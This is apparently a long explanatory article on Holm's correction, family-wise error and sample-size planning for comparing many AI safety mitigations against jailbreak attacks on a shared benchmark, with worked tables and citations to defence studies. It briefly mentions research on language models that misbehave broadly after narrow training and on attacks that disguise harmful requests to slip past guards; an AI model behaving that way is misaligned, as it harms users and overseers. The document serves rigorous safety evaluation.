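# Holm's correction and sample-size planning for comparing many safety interventions on a shared benchmark

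## Why comparing many safety interventions on one benchmark produces false findings

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks on which developers measure how often an AI system behaves harmfully. Teams use benchmarks to choose between ways of making a system safer, and they usually test several candidates on the same benchmark, such as different system prompts, filters, and training recipes. Each extra candidate raises the odds that at least one will look like an improvement by luck. This is called the multiple comparisons problem. Holm's correction, which Sture Holm published in 1979, is a standard remedy that sets a stricter threshold of evidence the more comparisons a team makes. Meeting a stricter threshold takes more data, so a team that plans to use the correction should first work out how many prompts its benchmark needs.

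### A benchmark run

A benchmark's items are its individual prompts or tasks. In a run, the team gives every item to a reference system, called the baseline, and to each variant it wants to test, called an intervention. An intervention is usually a mitigation, such as a filter that blocks some outputs, but a team that studies attacks can test attack variants in the same way. A judge then labels each response harmful or safe. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches the response for certain phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate is the average of these values, which is the share of items for which the judge labels the system's response harmful.

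A single benchmark run can allow more than a thousand comparisons. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 100 harmful prompts, with 20 attacks and nine defences. Some methods need access to a model's internals and cannot run on every model, which left 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence (counting "no attack" and "no defence" as options). Three judges scored each combination. Of these combinations, 1,455 include a defence, and a reader could compare each one with the same model and attack undefended.

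### An example with 12 mitigations

In a smaller case, a team compares each of 12 mitigations with one unmitigated baseline on the same items. The baseline has an attack success rate of 30%, and the team wants to be able to detect a mitigation that lowers it to 20%.

A fall of ten points does not mean that 10% of the items became safe and the rest stayed as they were. Mitigations also break things. Here 14% of items change from harmful to safe and 4% change from safe to harmful, which gives the following picture for one mitigation that works:

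| | Harmful with mitigation | Safe with mitigation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at baseline | 16% | 14% | 30% |
| Safe at baseline | 4% | 66% | 70% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Only the 18% of items on which the two systems differ carry any information about which is safer.

### What a single test can get wrong

If the rate fell from 30% to 20%, it may seem that there is nothing left to test. As a statement about these particular items, that is right. Chouldechova and colleagues make the point with an imagined clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Nobody disputes that 65 is more than 40. But a doctor who calls the new treatment better is talking about patients who were not in the trial, and that claim needs at least a hypothesis test. A team that calls a mitigation effective is likewise talking about harmful requests that are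 not in its benchmark. (Chouldechova and colleagues worry even more about whether two attack success rates measure the same thing in the first place, a problem that no significance test can fix.)

In a hypothesis test, the null hypothesis here is that the mitigation makes no difference to the attack success rate in the wider set of requests. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the mitigation is useless. Before the run, the team chooses a significance level α, by convention usually 5%, and it declares a difference real if the p-value is no higher than α. Declaring a difference real when the null hypothesis is true is a false positive. With α at 5%, a useless mitigation has a 5% chance of producing one. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated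 size if that effect exists.

A useless mitigation still changes responses, because almost any change to a prompt tips some borderline items one way or the other. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that when a model samples its answers at random, its results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models. Suppose that a useless mitigation flips as many items as in the table, but evenly, 9% in each direction. On a benchmark of 100 items, the measured difference then has a standard deviation of about four points, so a fall from 30% to 26% could easily occur by chance.

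### What happens with twelve

Now suppose that all 12 mitigations are useless. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 12 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 54%. So the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

This probability of one or more false positives among a set of comparisons is the family-wise error rate, and the set is the family. For K independent tests in which every null hypothesis is true, the rate equals 1 − (1 − α)^K. At α = 0.05, it is 64% for 20 tests and 92% for 50. The team in the example wants a rate of 5% across all 12 comparisons, which is what a reader would probably take "significant at 5%" to mean.

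The 46% figure assumes independent tests, but the 12 comparisons share a baseline. If the baseline scores low by chance, all 12 mitigations look better at once. This dependence usually brings the family-wise error rate below 46%, though false positives then tend to occur together. Whatever the dependence, the rate cannot exceed 12 × 5% = 60%. The 46% figure also counts false findings of harm, because an ordinary two-sided test can err in either direction. If we count only false improvements, each test has a 2.5% chance of error, and about 26% of sets of 12 useless mitigations would still yield at least one "success" if the tests were independent.

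Picking the best-scoring mitigation can also mislead an honest team, even if it calculates no p-values. If 12 mitigations have no effect, and the comparisons are independent and use 100 items with the noise described above, the best-looking one will appear to cut attack success by about seven points on average. That is most of the ten-point improvement the team was hoping for.

If none of the nine defences in the run by Hong and colleagues had any effect, testing all 1,455 defended combinations at the 5% level would still produce about 73 significant results. Most of the defences do work, so this is not an estimate of errors in their results, and they report averages with confidence intervals for their main claims. But they also count how often each defence gains more than one percentage point, and with 100 prompts, one point is one prompt. RPO, an optimised safety prompt, exceeded that threshold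 in 39 of 100 combinations, although it raised the harmful-output rate by 3.2 points on average, as scored by the main judge. Some of the gains are surely real, because RPO did very well against two of the attacks, but those two can account for at most ten of the 39. A one-point threshold cannot separate small real effects from luck in the rest.

A cleaner example comes from outside AI safety. Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, compared a scheduling algorithm with seven versions of itself, each lacking one or more components, on 200 test problems. Two of the seven comparisons had p-values of 0.032 and 0.043. Either would have counted as a finding at the 5% level if reported alone, but neither was significant after Holm's correction. Campelo and Wanner concluded that the missing components have little effect, if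 any. They could be wrong, because the correction doesn't identify which small p-values are flukes. But with seven independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 30%.

### Missing the mitigations that work

A stricter significance threshold reduces false findings, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose the 12 mitigations all work as well as the one in the table, and the team has 100 items. By the usual normal approximation, a single test at 5% has power of about 66%, so the team should expect to miss four of the 12. Under the strictest threshold in Holm's procedure, which is 5%/12 or about 0.4%, the power of a comparison drops to about 30%. The team can reach its target of 80% by using more items.

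*evalci* cites a 2020 finding that many standard test sets in natural language processing are too small to reliably detect improvements of the size that papers claim on them. In safety work, this problem can be extreme because few events are informative. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) compares a defence for AI agents with a simpler one, a list of permitted actions. In one analysis, whenever the two defences gave different results on a pair of test cases, the attack got past only the simpler one, yet the p-value was 0.06. An exact two-sided test gives that value when there are only five such pairs, and with five pairs no result can be significant at the 5% level.

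A similar problem occurred in *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tested a defence in 15 combinations of model and task domain, with 70 attack tasks in each. The reduction in attack success was statistically significant in 13 combinations. In the other two, the undefended system had already resisted all but one or two of the 70 attacks, so even a perfect defence could not have produced a significant result. Those two results are therefore not evidence that the defence does not work.

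Rare harms make the problem worse, because a benchmark of ordinary size could miss a mitigation that halves the harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a system that gives no harmful responses on a benchmark of 520 prompts. That result is 0.77 times as likely if the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that. This is only weak evidence for the lower rate, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all.

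### Where the planning method comes from, and what it assumes

Campelo and Wanner's paper gives a method for choosing the sample size in advance, with a correction for many comparisons built in. They work on optimisation algorithms, where researchers routinely compare many variants of a search method on a collection of test problems. Their method calculates the number of test problems needed from the family-wise error rate, the desired power and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In principle, it is easy to apply to safety benchmarks by treating items as test problems and interventions as algorithms, but it is less clear whether the method's assumptions still hold there.

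The standard calculation assumes that the items are a random draw from a larger set. In optimisation, that set is the class of problems the algorithm is meant to solve. For language models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) posits a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation of questions from which the benchmark was drawn. In practice, benchmark developers mostly choose items by methods other than random sampling.

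The draws must also be independent. Twenty rewordings of one harmful request are not twenty separate pieces of evidence. When items come in related groups, the true uncertainty can be much larger than the estimate from a formula that assumes independence. Miller found it was three times as large on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the scoring has no shared error. The same judge scores all 13 systems in the example. If the judge tends to mistake a certain style of refusal for compliance, or the reverse, adding more items does not average out the error, which can bias every comparison where an intervention changes the style of the responses. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that tests on a language-model judge's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees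 closely with human raters.

Holm's procedure adjusts for the number of p-values but assumes each one is valid, so it does not fix these problems. If a group of related items or a biased judge has made every p-value too small, the corrected results will also be too optimistic.

### How rarely papers report statistics

Most papers that introduce benchmarks have no p-values to correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count. It used a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo cites this figure and adds that those papers did not necessarily use the right statistics. Two reviewers independently checked a sample of 46 papers and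 agreed only moderately across the whole questionnaire, so the figure is not precise to a decimal place, but no plausible amount of miscoding would turn 16% into a majority.

The survey covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1% of them concern alignment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures, and that benchmarks typically report this as a single number without a confidence interval. Yet 94% of the benchmarks include some acknowledgement of uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer. Miller describes the usual practice as "highest number is best", with the top score in bold whether or not anyone has tested the difference.

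Both reviews look at papers that introduce benchmarks. There seems to be no comparable count for papers that use a benchmark to compare mitigations, which may do better or worse. Some recent ones do test their results. *EvoSafeHarness* uses a paired test in each of its 15 cells, and *RuntimeTickets* applies Holm's adjustment, though to only two comparisons. Official guidance is still at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took public comments until March 2026 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

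## Deciding which comparisons to correct together

Any correction for multiple comparisons depends on K, the number of comparisons in the family. K depends on what the team wants to know, so the same 13 sets of scores can give 12 comparisons or 78.

### Counting the comparisons

A team that wants to know which mitigations beat the baseline has to test each of the 12 against it once, so K is 12. Statisticians call this design all-against-one. A team that wants to rank all 13 systems has to test every pair, which is the all-against-all design. There are A(A − 1)/2 pairs among A systems, so K is 78 for 13 systems.

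Campelo and Wanner note that researchers who compare optimisation algorithms test every pair by default, although only a complete ranking requires it. The extra comparisons make differences harder to detect, because Holm's procedure finds none significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 5% divided by K, the number of comparisons. The table shows the effect for the example and for a grid in which the team runs five attacks against all 13 systems.

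| Question | K | Threshold for the smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 12 mitigations differ from the baseline? | 12 | 0.0042 |
| How do all 13 systems rank? | 78 | 0.00064 |
| Which mitigations differ from the baseline under each of 5 attacks? | 60 | 0.00083 |
| How do all 13 systems rank under each of 5 attacks? | 390 | 0.00013 |

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared exam questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, narrowly missed significance in a second, equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. If Mistral-7B-v0.1 had been the reference model from the start, only its comparisons with the other five models would have needed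 correction, so K would have been five and the threshold 0.01.

Reporting fewer comparisons does not lower K. *evalci* ranks nine models and highlights only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but its correction covers all 36 pairs. That is the right number because which models are neighbours depends on the scores, so any of the 36 pairs could have been highlighted.

All-against-one comparisons don't test the mitigations against each other. If mitigation 3 passes and mitigation 7 fails, the team has not shown that 3 is better than 7. A team that wants to choose between them needs to include that comparison in the family too.

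One way to reduce K in a grid is to merge the attacks into a single outcome. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, studied guards, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a model. They used 11 attacks that disguise a harmful request, and counted an item as harmful if any of the 11 succeeded. This left 20 safety comparisons instead of the 220 they would have had with a separate test for each attack.

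Which comparisons survive correction depends on which attacks are included. One defence step decoded the disguised request before screening it, and another also screened the original text. With all 11 attacks, none of the ten decoding comparisons survived correction, while eight of the ten re-screening comparisons did. Without the attack that hides the request in a code-completion task, nine decoding comparisons and two re-screening comparisons survived.

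### One-sided tests

A one-sided test checks only for an improvement, and its p-value is half that of a two-sided test when the result goes in the predicted direction. Campelo and Wanner allow one-sided tests in an all-against-one design if finding an intervention equal to the reference would be as unwelcome as finding it worse. One-sided tests make no sense when a team tests every pair, because there is no reference system and so no direction to predict. A team using one-sided tests has to choose the direction before the run, because choosing it afterwards could turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04.

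Most teams would want to know if a mitigation makes attacks easier, even though they wouldn't deploy a useless one either. A one-sided test for improvement cannot establish this, so the example with 12 mitigations keeps two-sided tests. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how language models respond to stated scoring rules, used one-sided tests with Holm's correction. In one test, the effect ran opposite to the prediction and the p-value was 0.968. A two-sided test would have given about 0.06, close to a significant result in the opposite direction.

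### Approving a mitigation or screening candidates

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive, however many correct findings accompany it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that a team declares significant, counted as zero if no results are significant. Controlling it is less strict because correct findings lower that share.

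The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is no higher than i × α/K. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. Suppose five of the 12 mitigations have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.020, and the rest have p-values above 0.1. The fifth p-value is below 5 × 0.05/12 = 0.0208, so all five count as significant, compared with only two under Holm's procedure.

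Family-wise control is the better fit for approving a mitigation for deployment. The team will rely on the particular mitigation it deploys, and control of the false discovery rate gives no guarantee about any particular one. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests language models for consistent preferences, describes 5% control of the false discovery rate as a guarantee about the expected number of errors among the results declared significant. This is slightly too strong, because the guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions of the experiment. In a single run with three discoveries, all three may be false.

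In screening, a false positive leads to one unnecessary retest, but a good candidate that the team discards may never be tested again. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the false discovery rate for this kind of exploratory work. The retest needs new items, because the candidates were selected partly by luck on the original ones.

Controlling the false discovery rate also has a loophole, because adding mitigations that obviously work can help a weaker one pass. A mitigation with a p-value of 0.03 fails if the other 11 have larger p-values, since its threshold is 0.0042. Adding 20 mitigations that obviously work moves it to 21st of 32 and raises its threshold to 0.033, so it passes even though its own data haven't changed.

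### Which tests belong in one family

No theorem determines which comparisons belong in the same family. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) gives the example of an experiment that measures about 20,000 genes at several doses of a drug. Researchers usually correct across all the genes for one pair of doses, but they could also correct across all the pairs of doses for one gene.

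The most usable rule comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. It defines a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". It therefore corrects across the interventions it compares with one baseline, but leaves the main comparison in another measurement uncorrected because that was a single hypothesis fixed in advance. By this rule, the 12 mitigations are one family.

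*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) objects to using family-wise error rates in this way. It argues that such a rate applies to a claim about the whole family, for example that at least one mitigation works. Someone who claims only that mitigation 7 works is relying on one test, whose error rate is still 5%. This argument holds if the team would have reported on mitigation 7 whatever the result, but not if they put it in the headline because it had the smallest p-value of the 12.

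Many studies separate a primary family of tests, which carries the main claim, from secondary ones, and give each family its own 5% error rate. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026), a psychology study, has one primary hypothesis and two secondary ones, and applies Holm's correction only within the secondary pair. It notes that the chance of at least one false positive among the three can therefore reach 10%. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of AI agents that hand work to one another, has several small families, each defined before the runs it covers, and no correction across them. With F families, the chance of at least one false positive overall is at most F × 5%, so readers should count the families as well as the tests. A team with a single primary test can keep that chance to at most 5% by testing the secondary family only if the primary result is significant.

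### Over-refusal and utility

A mitigation can lower attack success by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Teams therefore often run a second set of tests on benign prompts to measure this over-refusal. If a team wants to report which of the 12 mitigations raise over-refusal, it is again picking out results from 12 tests, so those tests need their own correction.

Suppose the team will approve a mitigation for deployment only if it lowers attack success and raises over-refusal by less than three points. The null hypothesis of the second test should then be that over-refusal rises by three points or more, so that a significant result counts in the mitigation's favour. With an ordinary test for an increase, a mitigation would pass unless the team detected a rise in over-refusal. Testing more mitigations would make the correction stricter and those rises harder to detect, so more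 of the mitigations with side effects would pass.

Because approval requires success on both tests, the team can take the larger of the two p-values for each mitigation and apply Holm's procedure to the resulting 12 values, so the second test doesn't increase K.

### Three choices in defence papers from 2026

Zhang and colleagues declared three separate families: the 20 comparisons on safety, the same 20 on over-refusal, and 32 comparisons between the prompts they had used in development and fresh ones. Within each family they used the Bonferroni correction, which tests every p-value against α/K for a family of K comparisons. They corrected both safety and over-refusal because their main claim was about the trade-off between the two, and correcting only safety could have distorted that trade-off.

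The researchers hoped to find no difference in the family of 32, so the correction worked in their favour. Two of the 32 p-values were below 0.05, and neither remained significant after correction. A better reason for reassurance is that chance alone would produce 1.6 such values on average. None of the three families included the comparison that matters most to a buyer, between a guard alone and a guard with every added step, but the researchers did report that all ten of its safety gains met the threshold for 20 tests.

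*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested security instructions for coding agents. It compared two versions of the instructions with five rival defences on six models, which makes 60 comparisons for each type of harm. The correction was applied within each version and model, so each family had five tests and a threshold of 0.01. A correction across all 60 would have started at 0.0008. With 12 separate families, the chance of at least one false positive across them could be as high as 60%, the same bound as for 12 uncorrected tests.

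For harmful commands this hardly matters, since 54 of the 60 comparisons passed and at most 0.6 false positives would be expected. For malware generation, 31 passed, but those tests used only eight categories of malware. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.0078, so none could have passed a correction across all 60.

Wu and colleagues gave no p-value for over-refusal because the rival defences never refused a benign task. No defence can improve on a rate of zero, but a test can still detect an increase. Their worst configuration refused 16.3% of 731 benign tasks, and a paired test on the tasks would have clearly shown that increase.

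Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, did not correct for multiple comparisons across 30 combinations of model and defence. Attack success was higher with the defence than without it in 11 of them. They called their marking of these 11 combinations descriptive, but they also concluded that defences sometimes make models less safe.

The largest rise, from 24% to 38%, has a p-value of about 0.03 by the unpaired test they used elsewhere, so it would not be significant after correcting for 30 comparisons. Another cell's rise, from 0% to 11%, has a p-value below 0.001 and would still be significant. The conclusion therefore holds, but with less evidence than the count of 11 cells implies. Seven of the 11 involve models that resisted every attack at baseline, so chance could only raise their rates.

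### When the competitors change the verdict

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues argue in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) that the conclusion about two methods should not depend on which other methods appear in the same paper. They took published results for 23 time-series classification algorithms on 108 datasets and chose four algorithms to keep in every comparison. They then added different sets of four others and, each time, tested all 28 pairs among the eight with Holm's correction.

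The six pairs inside the core had the same data and the same uncorrected p-values every time, but which of them were significant after correction depended on the competitors. There are 3,876 ways to choose four competitors from the remaining 19. Across these sets, the six pairs showed four different patterns of significance. The patterns occurred with 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 sets, so none held for as many as half.

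This happens because Holm's threshold loosens with each test that passes. A pair with a p-value of 0.003 fails if ten of the 28 pairs have passed before it, because its threshold is then 0.05/18 = 0.0028. It passes if 15 have passed before it, because the threshold is then 0.05/13 = 0.0038. An author can therefore help a favoured comparison pass by replacing a strong competitor with one that loses to every other method. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificially weakened copy of one of the two methods under comparison.

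Their examples all replace some competitors with others. Adding competitors without removing any cannot make an existing comparison significant under Holm's procedure. Each new test raises K by one, which makes the threshold stricter, and a new test that passes easily only returns the threshold to where it was. (The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure lacks this protection, which is why the loophole with 20 easy wins exists.) Dropping competitors, however, can make a remaining comparison significant.

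Adding comparisons also helps an author who wants a non-significant result. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that the inventor of a new algorithm can include enough others to claim it is not significantly worse than the best. A developer could likewise add enough interventions to claim that its own does not cause significantly more over-refusal than the best one.

They propose dropping the correction and reporting, for each pair, the average difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value that readers should treat as a description of the data. The result for a pair then stays the same from one paper to the next. But a reader who scans 12 such p-values for any below 0.05 faces the original multiple comparisons problem again.

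### Fixing the family before the run

A team should write down which tests belong to the family before it sees any results. Then nobody can choose tests for their effect on the adjusted p-values, and readers can spot later changes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) had a registered family of five tests, but an earlier revision of the paper applied Holm's correction to 16. That revision treated some secondary tests as primary and left out a registered one. The later version went back to the registered family and disclosed the error.

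Even in a registered family, whether one comparison passes depends on the results of the others. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, gives an example with a fixed family of 12 comparisons. If two systems differ on eight items and all eight favour the same system, the p-value is 0.0078. That is above the first threshold of 0.0042, so the comparison fails if no other has a smaller p-value. It passes if six others have already passed, because the threshold is then 0.0083.

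The error control still holds because, once six null hypotheses have been rejected, only six remain that could produce a false positive, and the 5% is divided among only those. A team that wants a verdict that doesn't depend on the other results can test every comparison at 5%/12 or make one comparison its only primary test.

Registration also doesn't settle disagreements between teams. Two teams with identical data on a mitigation can reach opposite conclusions about it because one registered five comparisons and the other 50. If they publish every uncorrected p-value in the family, readers can at least redo the correction with a different K.

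Work done before registration is harder to account for. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that K should include every variant the researchers tried and discarded, but doubt that this is feasible. If a team has spent weeks tuning its mitigations on the benchmark, a K of 12 is too low. Testing on fresh items is a better remedy than raising K, because the mitigations cannot have been tuned to them. Zhang and colleagues reran their whole grid on 100 prompts that they had not used in any design decision, and re-screening again lowered attack success in all ten combinations of guard and model.

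If a registered comparison produces no result, for instance because the mitigation crashes the system, it should stay in the family with a p-value of 1. In the example, K stays at 12 even if only ten mitigations finish the run.

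## Applying Holm's procedure and reading its result

After the run, the team has K p-values, one for each comparison in the family. Bonferroni's correction compares all of them to α/K, while Holm's procedure starts at α/K and relaxes the threshold each time a comparison passes. In *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, Holm (1979) argued that researchers should use his procedure wherever they were using plain Bonferroni, because it never rejects fewer false null hypotheses and needs no extra assumptions.

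### The procedure, step by step

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: p(1), p(2), …, p(K).
2. Compare p(1) with α/K. If it is larger, stop. No comparison is significant.
3. Otherwise the first comparison is significant. Compare p(2) with α/(K − 1), then p(3) with α/(K − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison fails, and so do all those with larger p-values.

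The table applies these steps to one possible outcome of the run with 12 mitigations, numbered by p-value. All nine mitigations with p-values below 0.05 lowered attack success.

| Mitigation | p-value | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | Passes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0024 | every method |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | every method |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0050 | 0.030 | every method |
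| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.043 | all except Bonferroni |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00625 | 0.048 | all except Bonferroni |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0071 | 0.063 | Benjamini–Hochberg, no correction |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.072 | Benjamini–Hochberg, no correction |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.10 | Benjamini–Hochberg, no correction |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.16 | no correction |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.017 | 0.63 | none |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.025 | 0.96 | none |
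| 12 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.96 | none |

Holm's procedure stops at mitigation 6, because the p-value of 0.0090 is above the threshold of 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so five mitigations pass. Nine would pass without correction, eight under Benjamini–Hochberg (which controls the false discovery rate instead), and three under Bonferroni.

Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, a rule that is easy to get wrong. Campelo and Wanner write that it rejects every null hypothesis up to the largest rank that meets its threshold, but that is Yosef Hochberg's procedure. Suppose mitigation 4 had a p-value of 0.0058. It would miss its threshold of 0.0056, and Holm's procedure would stop with three passes. Mitigation 5's p-value would still be below its own threshold, so the rule in Campelo and Wanner's text would pass all five. Their results table does stop at the first failure, after 12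 of 21 comparisons, and both rules give the same answer on their data.

Software usually reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with α. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* gives the formula, which in this notation is

adjusted p(j) = the largest value of min(1, (K − i + 1) × p(i)) for i = 1, …, j.

For mitigation 5, this is 8 × 0.0060 = 0.048. Taking the largest value so far keeps the adjusted p-values in the same order as the originals. Mitigation 12 would otherwise get 0.77, which is less than mitigation 11's 0.96, so it also gets 0.96. Comparing an adjusted p-value with α/K instead of α would correct for multiple comparisons twice.

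This rule can give several comparisons the same adjusted p-value. In *evalci*'s ranking of nine models, the gaps of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points between neighbours all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Their unadjusted p-values are the three largest of the 36. The smallest of the three, multiplied by three, is 0.065, and the other two get the same adjusted value. The tie doesn't mean that the evidence for the three gaps is equally strong.

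### Why the error rate stays at or below 5%

Suppose that m of the K null hypotheses are true, though the team doesn't know m or which ones they are. If the procedure produces any false positive, let j be the step at which it first rejects a true null hypothesis. The j − 1 hypotheses it rejected earlier were all false. There are only K − m false null hypotheses, so j − 1 ≤ K − m, which rearranges to K − j + 1 ≥ m. The threshold at step j, α/(K − j + 1), is therefore at most α/m.

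A false positive can therefore occur only if at least one of the m true null hypotheses has a p-value of α/m or less. Each has a p-value that low with probability at most α/m. The probability that at least one does is no greater than the sum of these probabilities (the Bonferroni inequality), so the probability of a false positive is at most m × α/m = α.

For example, if four of the 12 mitigations are useless, a false positive requires one of those four to have a p-value of at most 0.0125. The chance of that is at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%.

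The inequality holds however the events depend on each other, so the shared baseline does not weaken the guarantee. The proof also works for any m, which statisticians call strong control. Weak control limits false positives only when every null hypothesis is true. A team has only weak control if it runs one overall test for any difference among the systems and, when that test is significant, tests each mitigation at 5%. If one mitigation obviously worked and 11 had no effect, the overall test would be significant, and the tests of those 11, if independent, would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive.

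Strictly, with two-sided tests the proof covers the claim that a mitigation makes a difference, but not that it makes things better. Holm's remedy is to enter two one-sided null hypotheses for each comparison, which makes 24 in the example. Only three mitigations would then pass, because mitigation 4's one-sided p-value of 0.0024 is just above its threshold of 0.05/21 = 0.00238. The remedy removes only a small risk, since a harmful mitigation has at most about a 0.3% chance of passing as helpful at the thresholds that the first five mitigations met.

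Holm also gave a weighted version for families in which some comparisons matter more. The team assigns each comparison a weight before the run, divides each p-value by its weight, and sorts the quotients. At each step it compares the smallest remaining quotient with α divided by the sum of the remaining weights. If the mitigation the team most wants to deploy has a weight of 3 and the other 11 each have a weight of 1, that mitigation's p-value starts with a threshold of 3 × 0.05/14 = 0.011, and the others start at 0.0036.

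### Closed testing and Hochberg's variant

Holm's procedure is one case of a general method called closed testing. To declare that mitigation A works, the team must reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that A has no effect and every joint hypothesis that includes it, such as "neither A nor B has an effect". This controls the family-wise error rate because one of the joint hypotheses covers exactly the mitigations that have no effect, so it is true. The team can only get a false positive if it rejects that hypothesis, and a test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

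Hommel (1988) noted that closed testing leads directly to Holm's procedure if the team tests every joint hypothesis by Bonferroni's rule. The team then rejects a joint hypothesis about r mitigations if any of their p-values is at most α/r. With 12 mitigations, closed testing covers 4,095 hypotheses, including the single ones, but Holm's procedure gives the same results in at most 12 steps.

A more sensitive test of the joint hypotheses gives a more powerful procedure. Simes's test rejects a joint hypothesis about r mitigations if, for any i, the i-th smallest of their p-values is at most iα/r. Hommel built a procedure on this test, and Hochberg (1988), in *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, derived a simpler one that is slightly less powerful. (Other procedures, such as Dunnett's, gain power from the correlation between comparisons.)

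Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If that is at most α, every comparison passes. If not, the procedure moves to the second-largest, with a threshold of α/2, then the third-largest, with a threshold of α/3, and so on. The first comparison to meet its threshold passes, as does every comparison with a smaller p-value. Any comparison that passes under Holm's procedure also passes under Hochberg's.

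The extra power requires an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. Hochberg's proof assumed independent p-values, and *Generalizing Simes' test and Hochberg's stepup procedure* (2008) notes that later work extended the result to positive dependence, which roughly means that the p-values tend to rise and fall together. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), is more cautious. It says the procedure usually controls the error rate for positively correlated outcomes but is not guaranteed to, and fails for some negatively correlated ones.

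With two useless mitigations, the error rate of Hochberg's procedure can reach 7.5%, while that of Holm's is at most 5%. Hochberg's procedure makes an error if either p-value is at most 0.025 or if both are at most 0.05. In the worst case, the p-values are never both at most 0.025 in the same run. Each is at most 0.025 in 2.5% of runs, and both fall between 0.025 and 0.05 in another 2.5%, for a total of 7.5%.

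Comparisons that share a baseline usually meet the positive dependence condition, but the condition is harder to defend when a team tests every pair of systems. If system B scores high by chance, B minus A rises while C minus B falls. In the worked example, neither Hochberg's nor Hommel's procedure passes a sixth mitigation. Holm's procedure is the better default unless the team has checked the condition.

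### The case for plain Bonferroni

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) draws on experience at Spotify to defend the Bonferroni correction, the only one the company's experimentation platform supports. The argument concerns online tests that compare two versions of a product on several metrics, but much of it also applies to benchmarks.

The best reason to use Bonferroni is that it provides simultaneous confidence intervals, each of which excludes zero exactly when its comparison passes Bonferroni's test. Simultaneous intervals have at least a 95% probability of all containing their true values. The team calculates each interval at the level 1 − α/K, which is 99.6% for 12 comparisons. Under the normal approximation, each interval then extends 2.87 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96.

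Suppose that each estimated difference in the example has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is about what 130 items would give. The p-values then imply these results:

| Mitigation | Fall in attack success (points) | Simultaneous 95% interval | Holm's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 3.1 to 23.7 | passes |
| 3 | 10.7 | 0.4 to 21.0 | passes |
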